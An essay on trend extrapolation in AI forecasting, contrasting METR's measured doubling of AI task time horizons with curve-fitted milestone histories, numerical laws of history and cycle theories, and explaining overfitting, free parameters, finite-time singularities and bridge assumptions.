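# Curve-Fitted History and Sound Trend Extrapolation in AI Forecasting

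## What a forecast from a curve is made of

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by measuring it over time, fitting a line or curve to the measurements, and extending that curve to read off later values. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it often because much of the field's data consists of dated numbers, such as the amount of arithmetic used to train a system, the scores systems reach on tests, and the price of computing. Some writers use a similar but less respectable method. They fit curves to lists of great historical events, find a law of acceleration or a repeating cycle in them, and announce a date for the next upheaval.

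Curve-fitted history and sound trend extrapolation can look much the same. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) plotted milestones of biological evolution and technology, among them the Cambrian explosion and the printing press, and found that the gaps between them shrink along "a very pervasive straight line". He expects this acceleration to lead, around 2045, to a "singularity", a change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, plots the length of the software tasks that AI systems complete, measured by the time a human professional needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Both charts use logarithmic scales and both sets of points fall close to a straight line, so a reader can't tell from the straightness alone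 which forecast to believe.

### Logarithmic axes and doubling time

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts. The values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, and the step from 2 seconds to 4 seconds is as long as the step from 2 hours to 4 hours. Exponential growth plotted against time on this axis is a straight line. If a quantity starts at A and doubles every d years, its value after t years is A × 2^(t/d). The base-2 logarithm of that is log₂ A + t/d, which is the equation of a line with slope 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

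METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or a little under twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), and at that rate the increase would take about six and a half years. The two models came out a little over six years apart, which is consistent with o3 lying above the fitted line.

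METR's chart has a logarithmic scale for task length and a linear scale for time. Kurzweil's has logarithmic scales on both axes, with time before the present on the horizontal axis and the gap until the next milestone on the vertical. A straight line on his chart means, roughly, that each gap is a fixed fraction of the distance to the present. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) describes the gaps between major inventions as several thousand years long 10,000 years ago and a few decades long a century ago. The line in Kurzweil's book stops about thirty years before the book's publication. The article extends it to the previous month, which puts world-changing inventions about a week apart.

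That result follows from the chart's axes. As the distance to the present goes to zero, so do the gaps, and the milestones cluster at whatever date the chart-maker counts back from. Kurzweil replied by e-mail that extending such a plot is not valid and that he drew it only to show past acceleration. He bases his date on a separate trend in computing power. He wrote that extending a trend is legitimate on a chart with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic value axis, provided that someone has also shown that the process will not level off. METR's chart has the right axes, but it is harder to say whether anyone has shown that its trend will not level off.

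### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth adds an amount proportional to the present size (dy/dt = ky), and so the doubling time never changes. With a doubling time of two years:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |

The numbers get very large, but they are finite in every year anyone cares to name.

Hyperbolic growth adds an amount proportional to the square of the present size (dy/dt = ky²). Each time the quantity doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. The formula 10/(10 − t) behaves this way:

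| Year | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.375 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | infinite |

The doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of 10 years. In year 10 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. Fitting a hyperbola to rising data always produces such a date, whether or not anything will happen then. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before that date.

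A shrinking doubling time does not by itself produce a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He describes this as exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. On such a curve the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". His Singularity is a point at which humans can no longer keep up.

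Logistic growth has a ceiling K, and it slows as the quantity comes near it (dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)). With a ceiling of 100 and nearly the same early pace as the exponential example:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 91.2 |

The two curves differ by about 3% in year 4, which is far less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI, but by a factor of eleven in year 20.

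### The points and the measure

A forecast from a curve has six parts: the points, the measure, the curve, the reason the curve should continue, a test on data not used to fit the curve, and a bridge assumption that connects some level of the measured quantity to an event in the world. A flaw in any one of these is enough to spoil the forecast.

It matters who chose the points on a curve, and when. Post-hoc selection means choosing events, data, start dates or break points after seeing which choice gives the pattern, and a line produced this way is mostly evidence about those choices. Kurzweil answered this objection by drawing on fourteen lists that other people had compiled. METR has less choice over its points because they are AI models, and the companies decide when those appear, though METR decides which ones to test. On its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier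 AI Models*, METR warns that the record is incomplete and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it has not measured. But it also states a policy of publishing every estimate it can stand behind once a model is public, which leaves little room to omit points that don't fit the trend.

The measure has to be the same across the whole chart. Kurzweil measures the gap between major events, but no single standard for what counts as major covers both the Cambrian explosion and the printing press. METR uses minutes of human work, a unit that is the same in 2019 and 2026. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, but METR (2026) found that this barely changed the long-run doubling time, which was 195.8 days with the old tasks and 196.5 with the new. A more serious problem is that by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons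 above 16 hours.

Calling growth "exponential" is a claim about ratios, and ratios need a scale with a true zero, so 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares METR's chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many tests. AI progress looks like a straight line on the index, but it curves upward on METR's chart when drawn with ordinary axes. Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. METR's finding still holds, since the task lengths did double repeatedly, but the further claim that AI capability is growing exponentially needs its own argument.

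### The curve: free parameters and overfitting

A free parameter is a number in a formula that the forecaster sets to fit the data and has not fixed beforehand. A straight line has two, its height and its slope. A fourth-degree polynomial, a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴, has five. Suppose that some quantity really equals x, and that someone measures it five times with errors of up to 0.3:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
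|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

The best straight-line fit to these points is about 0.07 + 0.99x. It misses all five by up to a third of a unit, while the polynomial goes exactly through every one. At x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line gives 6.0 and the polynomial gives 14.2. At x = 7 the polynomial gives 41.3.

For evenly spaced points, the polynomial's sixth value is the first measurement, minus 5 times the second, plus 10 times the third, minus 10 times the fourth, plus 5 times the fifth. An error in any one measurement is therefore multiplied by up to 10 in the forecast. If the third measurement had been 3.0 instead of 3.3, the polynomial's sixth value would drop to 11.2, while the line's would move from 6.01 to 5.95.

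A curve is overfitted when it matches the chance features of past data so closely that it predicts new data worse. A curve with five free parameters can match any five points, so a perfect fit gives no information about the process that produced them. METR's trend has a low risk of overfitting because it fits two parameters to a dozen leading models released between 2019 and 2025.

The number of parameters in a formula can understate how flexible the fit is, though. Being able to move the start date, leave out an event, or split one event into two adds flexibility just as an extra parameter does. A scheme for dating history can have only two parameters in its equation but depend on dozens of such choices about its list of events. The simplest curve is not always right, either. If the true process had been bending upward, the straight line would have missed the bend.

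### Past the last point

A close fit describes the points already on the chart, and a scheme can have one and still be wrong, as the week between great inventions shows. A trend can also hold for a long time without an agreed cause. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had run for decades when Kurzweil remarked in 2001 that he had seen little written about its ultimate source. Chips kept improving while people disagreed about the cause. Kurzweil quoted a view from IBM that the law was only a set of industry expectations and goals, but he preferred his own explanation, that technology evolves and each generation of tools helps build the next.

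METR's trend is in a similar position. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons with different statistical models. They point out that release dates are not used to calculate a horizon, so the growth over time is "entirely empirical", and they do not challenge it. It is reassuring that the method does not force the points into line, but it also does not explain why they line up. Knowing the cause of a trend helps most in predicting when it will stop. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because transistor features would by then be only a few atoms wide, and a forecaster with only the trend line could not have given that warning.

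An out-of-sample test checks a fitted curve against data that weren't used to fit it. *Cross-validation*, which Nguyen and Fithian use, hides some of the task results and checks how well the rest predict them. This tests the horizon estimates but not the trend over time. Testing the trend requires holding back data by date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, fits METR's trend only to models from before the spread of coding agents and compares the extended line with the models that came later. The paper cautions that such a check "cannot validate the future path", but the line could have failed it. Milestone lists seldom allow even this check, because nobody knows yet which events of the last few years will count as milestones.

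The last part of a forecast is the bridge assumption, which links the measured trend to the event being forecast. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if their trend simply continues, AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That calculation applies to tasks like METR's. Using it to date the automation of software engineering requires assuming that a month-long horizon on those tasks amounts to doing the job. METR rejects the equivalent assumption for an eight-hour horizon. Its human times come from people new to the project, its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kurzweil's argument needs a much larger bridge assumption, that a computer with the processing power of a human brain will have human intelligence.

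Early evidence on METR's bridge comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026. It reports METR's latest measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The newest models did reach a standard that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI is therefore improving on this kind of work too, but Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish, and forecasters cannot extrapolate without a trend.

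## Which events go on the curve: milestone lists and the singularity

The milestone charts that point to a singularity depend on how a handful of people chose the events in history that mattered most.

Kurzweil attributes the crowding of recent milestones to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which extends his idea that each generation of tools helps build the next to biological evolution. He estimates that the "paradigm shift rate", the frequency of basic changes in how people do things, doubles about every ten years. At the pace of 2000, he calculates, the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress, and the twenty-first will amount to about 20,000. Both figures follow from adding up the decades, since 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) is 20 and 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460.

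A rate that doubles every ten years doubles twenty times in two centuries, so change around 1800 should have been about a million times slower than around 2000. Kurzweil's own charts show a far smaller difference. In the list behind the chart he labels "Canonical Milestones", the gap after the Industrial Revolution is 125 years and the gap after the events of 1950 is 45.

### From 302 events to 28 milestones

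That list came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen sets of turning points from scientific sources, running from the big bang to the present, and used the spacing between turning points as a measure of complexity. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he merged the sets. He pooled 302 events and drew a histogram of how many fell in each period, with periods that get longer by a roughly constant factor further back in time. He took the peak of each cluster of bars as the date of one "canonical milestone", which gave him 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

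Modis acknowledges that his material was weak. Only twelve of his timelines were independent. One source sent him events without dates, and he supplied the dates himself. Another timeline consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole range with dates.

The lengthening periods are a bigger problem than the weak sources. A cluster can't be much narrower than the bars that make it up, so each stretch of the chart has room for only a few milestones. Because the stretches grow by a constant factor, some of the regular spacing comes from how the chart is drawn. Radio, electricity, the automobile and the airplane share a single milestone around 1900, while the first orangutan gets one almost to itself. In the version of the list that Kurzweil used, the milestone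 19,200 years ago is techniques for starting fire and the one 11,000 years ago is agriculture. The appendix to Modis's 2012 chapter swaps the two labels but keeps the dates. This is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the curve, which depends only on the dates.

To calculate "complexity" from the dates, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all canonical milestones are equally important. The change a milestone brings is therefore a constant divided by the time until the next one, so his complexity values contain no information beyond the dates.

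### Panov's formula

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, drew up a list at about the same time without knowing of Modis's. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, names nineteen "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life 4 billion years ago. The Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools and the first cities are among them, and the last is the information revolution of 1950. He admits that there is "no exact method" of selecting such events, offers the list as a hypothesis, and lets each date move by up to 30% of its distance from the present. He then fits this formula:

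t(n) = t* − T/αⁿ

Here n is the number of the event, counting from zero, and t(n) is its date. T is the length of the whole period. The acceleration factor α is the number of times shorter each phase is than the one before, and t* is the date at which the gaps shrink to nothing. T, α and t* are free parameters. Panov's best fit gives α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. With T rounded to 4 billion years, the formula produces a list like this:

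| Event number | Years before t* | Years to the next event | Events per thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.0000004 |
| 5 | 29.5 million | 18.4 million | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 217,000 | 136,000 | 0.007 |
| 15 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 18 | 84 | 53 | 19 |

In every row the gap is 63% of the distance to t*. To see why, call the distance of one event D. The next event is α times closer, at D/α, so the gap between them is D − D/α, or D × (1 − 1/α). With α = 2.67 the bracket is 0.63. Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(D) + log(0.63), which is a straight line of slope one on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The rate of events is one divided by the gap:

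rate = C/(t* − t), where C = α/(α − 1)

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t*. The derivation uses no facts about evolution, so any list in which each entry is closer to some date than the last by a constant ratio gives the straight line, the hyperbola and the singularity. The Washington Monthly's figure of a week between great inventions comes from the same arithmetic.

Panov cautions that his formula describes a pattern without explaining it, and that nobody should use it for serious prediction into the far future or the very distant past. He still extends it backwards as a hypothesis. If the chemistry that led to life belongs to the same sequence, the formula implies that this stage lasted 5 to 7 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. Geological evidence leaves less than 0.2 billion years for it. Panov calls this a "deep contradiction" and resolves it by proposing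 that the chemistry took place on older planets elsewhere in the Galaxy and that life or its precursors travelled here. The contradiction could instead be taken as evidence that the formula fails outside the range of the fit.

### Why the fits agree

Andrey Korotayev, who studies history with mathematical models, refitted both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He divided one by each gap between milestones to get a rate, then had a computer find the singular date that gave the closest fit. For Modis's milestones the date was 2029, and the fitted hyperbola was 2.054/(2029 − t) events per year. For Panov's the date was 2027. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.9989 for Modis's list and 0.9991 for Panov's. Korotayev also showed that a hyperbola fits Modis's list far better than an exponential does, which means that Kurzweil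 had misdescribed his own chart as exponential.

Korotayev had many complaints about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their events, and he seriously doubted both lists until he saw these results. He was persuaded because the two equations were nearly identical in all three parameters, even though Modis and Panov had no sources in common and had produced rather different lists. The parameters are the date, the constant C, and the power to which the time remaining is raised, which was 1.003 for one list and 1.01 for the other.

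The constant-ratio arithmetic makes this agreement much less surprising. A list with a constant ratio between successive events gives a power of exactly 1, and the constant C depends only on how finely the compiler divides history. A ratio of 2 gives a C of 2, and a ratio of 3 gives a C of 1.5. Two people who each want twenty or thirty events to cover several billion years will get a ratio between 2 and 3, and so nearly the same C.

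A curve can have a high R² and still miss individual points by a lot, because R² compares the misses with the whole range of rates, which spans about eight powers of ten in Modis's list. For example, Korotayev's formula puts about 100 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, while Modis's dates put them 71 million years apart. Even if the curve were typically wrong by a factor of two, R² would be about 0.98.

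The singular date, t*, is the parameter that matters for forecasting, and it comes almost entirely from the last few entries. Moving t* from Panov's 2004 to Korotayev's 2027 changes the distance to the invention of farming by about 0.2%, while Panov allows the date of any event to vary by 30%. For the Cambrian explosion the change is too small to notice. Each gap in Panov's list also implies its own singular date, because the gap should be 63% of the time from its start to the singularity. The gap from 750 BC, his date for the first great empires and philosophers, to the start of the Middle Ages in AD 500 implies a singularity in about 1250. The gap from 500 to 1500 implies about 2100, the gap from 1500 to 1830 implies 2028, and the gap from 1830 to 1950 implies 2022. The billions of years of evolution on the chart therefore have almost no effect on the date, which depends on what the compiler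 thought were the great events since about 1500.

Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between the two sets "really weak". He treats the difference as a sign that the lists are independent, but it also counts against them. If evolution had gone through a definite series of revolutions, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. That different events fall on the same curve suggests that the curve comes from how people space events when they write such lists.

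### Memory or real acceleration

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked on the neural networks behind much of modern AI, has both drawn a curve of this kind and doubted it. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with the mechanical calculator of 1623. Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer follows about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers about a century after that, and the World Wide Web half a century later, in 1990. Each gap is about half the previous one, and by continuing the pattern Schmidhuber expected the next radical change by 2015 and a convergence of history between 2030 and 2040. The series works only because he leaves out the transistor and the chip, which he regards as "rather predictable, incremental progress". Modis counts the transistor among the greatest milestones of the twentieth century.

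Schmidhuber then asks whether the speed-up is just a by-product of how people remember. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, he suggests a general rule that people and history books give equal space to each of a series of periods that get exponentially longer going back in time. He adds that this would explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near.

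A small example shows that his rule is enough. Suppose that one great event happened in every century of the last 10,000 years, with no acceleration, and that a compiler's chance of remembering an event is inversely proportional to its age. An event 100 years old is certain to make the list, one 1,000 years old has a 1 in 10 chance, and one 10,000 years old has a 1 in 100 chance. The compiler keeps about two of the nine events between 200 and 1,000 years old, and about two of the ninety between 1,100 and 10,000 years old. Successive events on the list are, on average, a factor of about 2.7 apart in age. The closeness to Panov's 2.67 is luck, since a better or worse memory would change the factor, but the list would still converge on the present. A compiler with the same memory in the year 1000 would have found a singularity around the year 1000. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the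 general point that the singularity looks near from anywhere on the curve.

Modis had raised the same possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, writing that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the pattern of his milestones. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what it was. His latest list groups social media with AI in its newest milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) replies that the very greatest events should survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten much. This is a fair reply about forgetting, but it means the forecast rests mostly on five gaps, of about 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, which he fits with a curve that has three free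 parameters.

According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, people sense ratios more than absolute differences, so the step from 10 to 20 years ago feels about as large as the step from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series from a list of events, but argues that the pattern in the Panov and Modis lists comes mainly from a real hyperbolic acceleration.

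His best evidence is world population, which does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones and which also followed a hyperbola, with a singular date of about 2027, until the early 1970s. He also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to Panov's α. This match follows from the algebra, so it is not independent confirmation. If population is proportional to 1/(2027 − t), and each event lies 2.67 times closer to 2027 than the one before, then population must grow 2.67 times between events, whichever events they are. The population data do show a real acceleration, which hardly anyone doubts, but they do not show that the milestone lists measure that acceleration or can date its end.

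In 2018, Korotayev read 2029 as a turning point after which the pace of change would slow, rather than a moment of infinite change, because population growth had left its hyperbola decades before the singular date and begun to level off. In 2025, *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, by Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, put the probability of artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) arriving by 2027–2029 "close to one" because these years "surprisingly coincide" with the date of the evolutionary singularity. That match is no reason to expect human-level AI in those years, though it may well arrive then. The curve implies only that the listed events will become infinitely frequent. Inferring a slowdown or human-level AI from this takes a different bridge assumption in each case, and the data support neither assumption.

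### What happened after the lists

The same milestones led Kurzweil to an exponential, Korotayev to a hyperbola, and Modis to a third curve, the bell-shaped rate of growth that goes with a logistic curve. In Modis's reading, change peaked in the mid-1990s and milestones will now come further and further apart. He found that this curve fitted the past only a little better than an exponential did and called that a weak argument. The forecasts were where they parted, and his 2012 chapter gives both:

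| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential curve | Bell-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis checked the exponential curve's predictions against twenty more years of data. The curve predicted its first three milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis reported that no milestone had appeared. By 2022 it predicted a new milestone every six days, which is plainly wrong. The earlier misses are less clear-cut, because Modis decided that nothing counted. A compiler who preferred the exponential could have nominated the smartphone for 2008 and the first GPT language model for 2018.

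Modis's own curve then missed as well. He had forecast the next milestone for 2033, 38 years after the Internet, but in 2025 he declared that it had been the emergence of AI in 2023. When he fitted the curve again with the new point, its peak fell between the Internet and AI, and the next milestone moved to about 2050–2052. He regards the new results as largely compatible with the old ones. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) keeps the forecast of another milestone around 2050 and suggests that the complexity of society may be at its peak now. Because the fitted peak moves forward when a new point is added, it is a poor guide to when complexity will actually peak, and the 2050 date has no more support than the 2033 date had.

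Other ways of counting put the peak of innovation in other centuries. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist whom Korotayev cites as evidence of a slowdown, counted innovations per head of world population and found a peak in 1873. His count of American patents per head peaked in 1916. Dividing by population matters a great deal because the number of people nearly quadrupled during the twentieth century, so total innovations could rise while the count per head fell. Historical lists may also be short of recent entries because nobody yet knows which recent inventions will last. This error has the opposite effect to fading memory, and nobody has shown which is larger in a given list.

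Some lists show no acceleration. Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, objects that milestone charts have no single measure, such as a number of people or of transistors, and so cannot yield a singularity in the mathematical sense. His own series contains only transformations of social structure since the beginning of farming. It follows T(n) = −11,214 + 1,893n, or one transformation every 1,893 years, and reaches its "global singularity", the formation of a single world society, in AD 3930. He also chose his events by hand, so his date deserves no more trust than the others. It falls nineteen centuries after Korotayev's, mostly because the two lists use different rules for which events count.

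### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a written rule for what counts as a milestone, made before anyone has looked at the spacing. Modis's 2025 study has a partial rule, which defines a "major" milestone as an event that appears at least twice in the pooled lists. This rule only works if the lists are independent. Modis wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and the four scientists whose individual suggestions he used had all seen his list before they proposed one or two additions. He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which learned from a great deal of existing writing about the milestones of history. Compilers in a fair test should not see each other's lists or know that anyone will draw a curve through their answers. The analyst should then plot the dates without sorting them into periods that grow by a constant factor.

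Blind lists from people living today could still share the same fading memory, so the test also needs lists written long ago. If the acceleration is real and points to about 2027, a list of great events from a book printed in 1900 should also point to about 2027, and its latest events should be about 80 years apart, which is 63% of the 127 years remaining. If fading memory produces the pattern, the 1900 list should converge on 1900, with its last few events only years or decades apart. The same comparison would work for chronologies and encyclopaedias from 1800, 1900 and 1950, which are easy enough to find.

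Others have been able to score Kurzweil's dated predictions about particular technologies because a reader can check whether a given device exists. Whether an event is as important as the printing press is a matter of opinion, so a forecaster who gives a date for the next milestone also has to say in advance who will decide whether an event qualifies, by what standard, and how many years afterward.

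## Laws of history drawn from numbers and cycles

Some writers have predicted the dates of future events from a numerical rule or a repeating cycle instead of a list of milestones. They then decide how to align that rule or cycle with the calendar.

### Henry Adams and the square root of 300

Henry Adams, an American historian, finished an essay called "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in January 1909. His brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), after Henry's death. The title comes from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who worked out rules for when a substance passes from one phase to another, as ice turns to water and water to steam. Adams proposed that human thought is also a substance and passes through phases just as abruptly. He replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration.

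The physics of the day made this look less strange than it does now. Research on radium had just shown that one kind of matter can turn into another, and most physicists believed in the ether, an invisible medium that carried light. Adams reasoned that if solids dissolve into liquids, liquids into gases, gases into electricity and electricity into ether, the series need not stop before it reached thought. The philosopher Auguste Comte had also divided the history of thought into stages eighty years earlier. But these were only analogies, and the physics had no bearing on how long a period of history lasts.

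Adams needed a rate to calculate a date. He believed that "nature loves the logarithm" and keeps returning to the inverse square, so he first tried gravity and compared human thought to a comet falling towards the sun. But on the comet's curve, thought would already have passed its closest approach and begun to slow down. The comet also sped up far too little to match the growth in the power at society's disposal, which he estimated had increased a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. That is about ten doublings in a century, the same pace Kurzweil later gave for his paradigm shift rate. Adams then turned to electricity and a different rule, in which the motion of each phase is the square of the one before. Applied to time, the rule makes each phase last the square root of its predecessor.

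He began the mechanical phase in 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and ended it in 1900, with radium:

- The mechanical phase lasted 300 years.
- The electric phase lasts √300, or about 17.5 years, and ends in 1917.
- The ethereal phase lasts √17.5, or about 4 years, and in 1921 it brings thought to "the limit of its possibilities".

If the mechanical phase lasts another century, the next two phases last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years. Adams called the difference negligible because the last phase is about four years long either way, but the extra century moves the predicted end date by about as much, to about 2025.

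The square root of 300 years is not a length of time until somebody chooses a unit. Adams worked in years. The same rule, with the same 300 years ending in 1900, gives other dates in other units:

| Unit | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
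| Days | 11 months | 18 days | 1900 |

Physical laws avoid this problem by including a constant that carries the units. The formula Adams printed for the comet has such a constant, but his rule for history does not.

The result also depends on the dates chosen for the mechanical phase. Adams allowed that its start could vary by two hundred years, which changes the result by only a few years, since a start in 1500 gives 1924 and a start in 1700 gives 1918. The end date matters far more. He suggested that a physicist might put it at about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, and the rule then brings thought to its limit in 1890, nearly twenty years before he wrote the essay. The rule also does not determine which phase is the last. Adams got 1921 by stopping after the ethereal phase, but repeated square roots shrink towards 1, not 0, so later phases would last 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years,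 and then about a year each for ever.

He acknowledged how loose the scheme was, offering it "merely for the amusement of guessing" and expecting the physicist "to assign new values to his variables" if it failed to match the facts. The rule allows 1890 and 1921 as well as 2025, so it deserves no credit if someone impressed by the AI of the mid-2020s counts 2025 as a hit.

### The Timewave

Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, built his "timewave" from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. The curve was supposed to chart the rise and fall of "novelty" through human history. The idea grew out of a trip to the Colombian jungle in the early 1970s, when he and his brother Dennis took large quantities of hallucinogens. Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* lists wars, revolutions, famines, plagues and scientific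 advances among the novel events, and these categories cover most of the events historians record.

The *I Ching* has 64 hexagrams, each a stack of six lines that are either broken or unbroken, in a traditional order known as the King Wen sequence. The British mathematician Matthew Watkins worked through the software that drew the wave and condensed its algorithm into one formula. As Watkins, in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*, explains it, the construction goes like this:

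1. Count how many lines change between each hexagram and the next. This gives 64 numbers, beginning 6, 2, 4, 4, 4, 3.
2. Draw the numbers as a zigzag, and pair it with the same zigzag turned through 180 degrees, so that one runs forwards and the other backwards.
3. Repeat the pair at three sizes over 384 steps: six copies at the original size, two copies three times as long, and one copy six times as long.
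4. At each step, measure how far apart the two zigzags are and how much their slopes differ. Weight the three sizes by 1, 3 and 6, and add everything up.

The result is 384 whole numbers, which a further calculation turns into a fractal, a curve with similar ups and downs at every scale. The curve has no dates on it, so McKenna had to choose the day on which it ends. Watkins was disappointed to learn that 21 December 2012 was "in no way calculated". McKenna had picked it because it gave the best match with the periods of history he considered novel, and he then used that match as his main evidence for the wave. A curve that rises and falls at every scale has a turn near almost any event, so someone who can slide it along the calendar and choose the events will find a good match somewhere.

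Watkins objected mainly to a step that the published account had left out. Partway through, the algorithm reverses the sign of half of the 64 slope differences. A footnote in the software manual called this the "mysterious 'half twist'" and described the reason for it as "not well understood at present". The half twist changes the wave. At step 40, for example, the distance between the zigzags contributes 23, and the slopes add 6 with the half twist and nothing without it, so the value is either 29 or 23.

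When Watkins and McKenna met in Mexico in 1996, McKenna agreed that the wave without the half twist did not resemble the history of novelty. He said that the twist preserved a geometric property of the zigzags, but Watkins showed that it did the opposite, because it flips signs according to the position along the wave and not the shape of the lines there. By Watkins's account, McKenna had admitted by the end of their talks that the theory seemed to have "no basis in rational thought", though McKenna's *Watkins Answered* goes back over the construction to defend it. Watkins also remarked that a different end date might make the wave without the twist fit history better. The end date was therefore a free parameter, as it would have been in any repaired wave. The wave's end date, 21 December 2012, passed without history ending.

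### Cycles that come from chance

Theories of cycles start from the real ups and downs of economies and societies. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev gave his name to waves of economic growth that last 40 to 60 years. William Strauss and Neil Howe divide American history into cycles of roughly 80 years, each with four "turnings", the last of which is a crisis. In *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago* (2020), the investment writer John Mauldin expects the present Fourth Turning to reach its climax in the mid- to late 2020s.

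The usual list of American crises is the Revolution, the Civil War, and the Depression with the Second World War. If they are dated from 1775, 1861 and 1941, the gaps are 86 and 80 years, and repeating those gaps would put the next crisis between 2021 and 2027. If the last crisis is dated from the crash of 1929 instead, the gaps are 86 and 68 years, and the next one would fall between 1997 and 2015.

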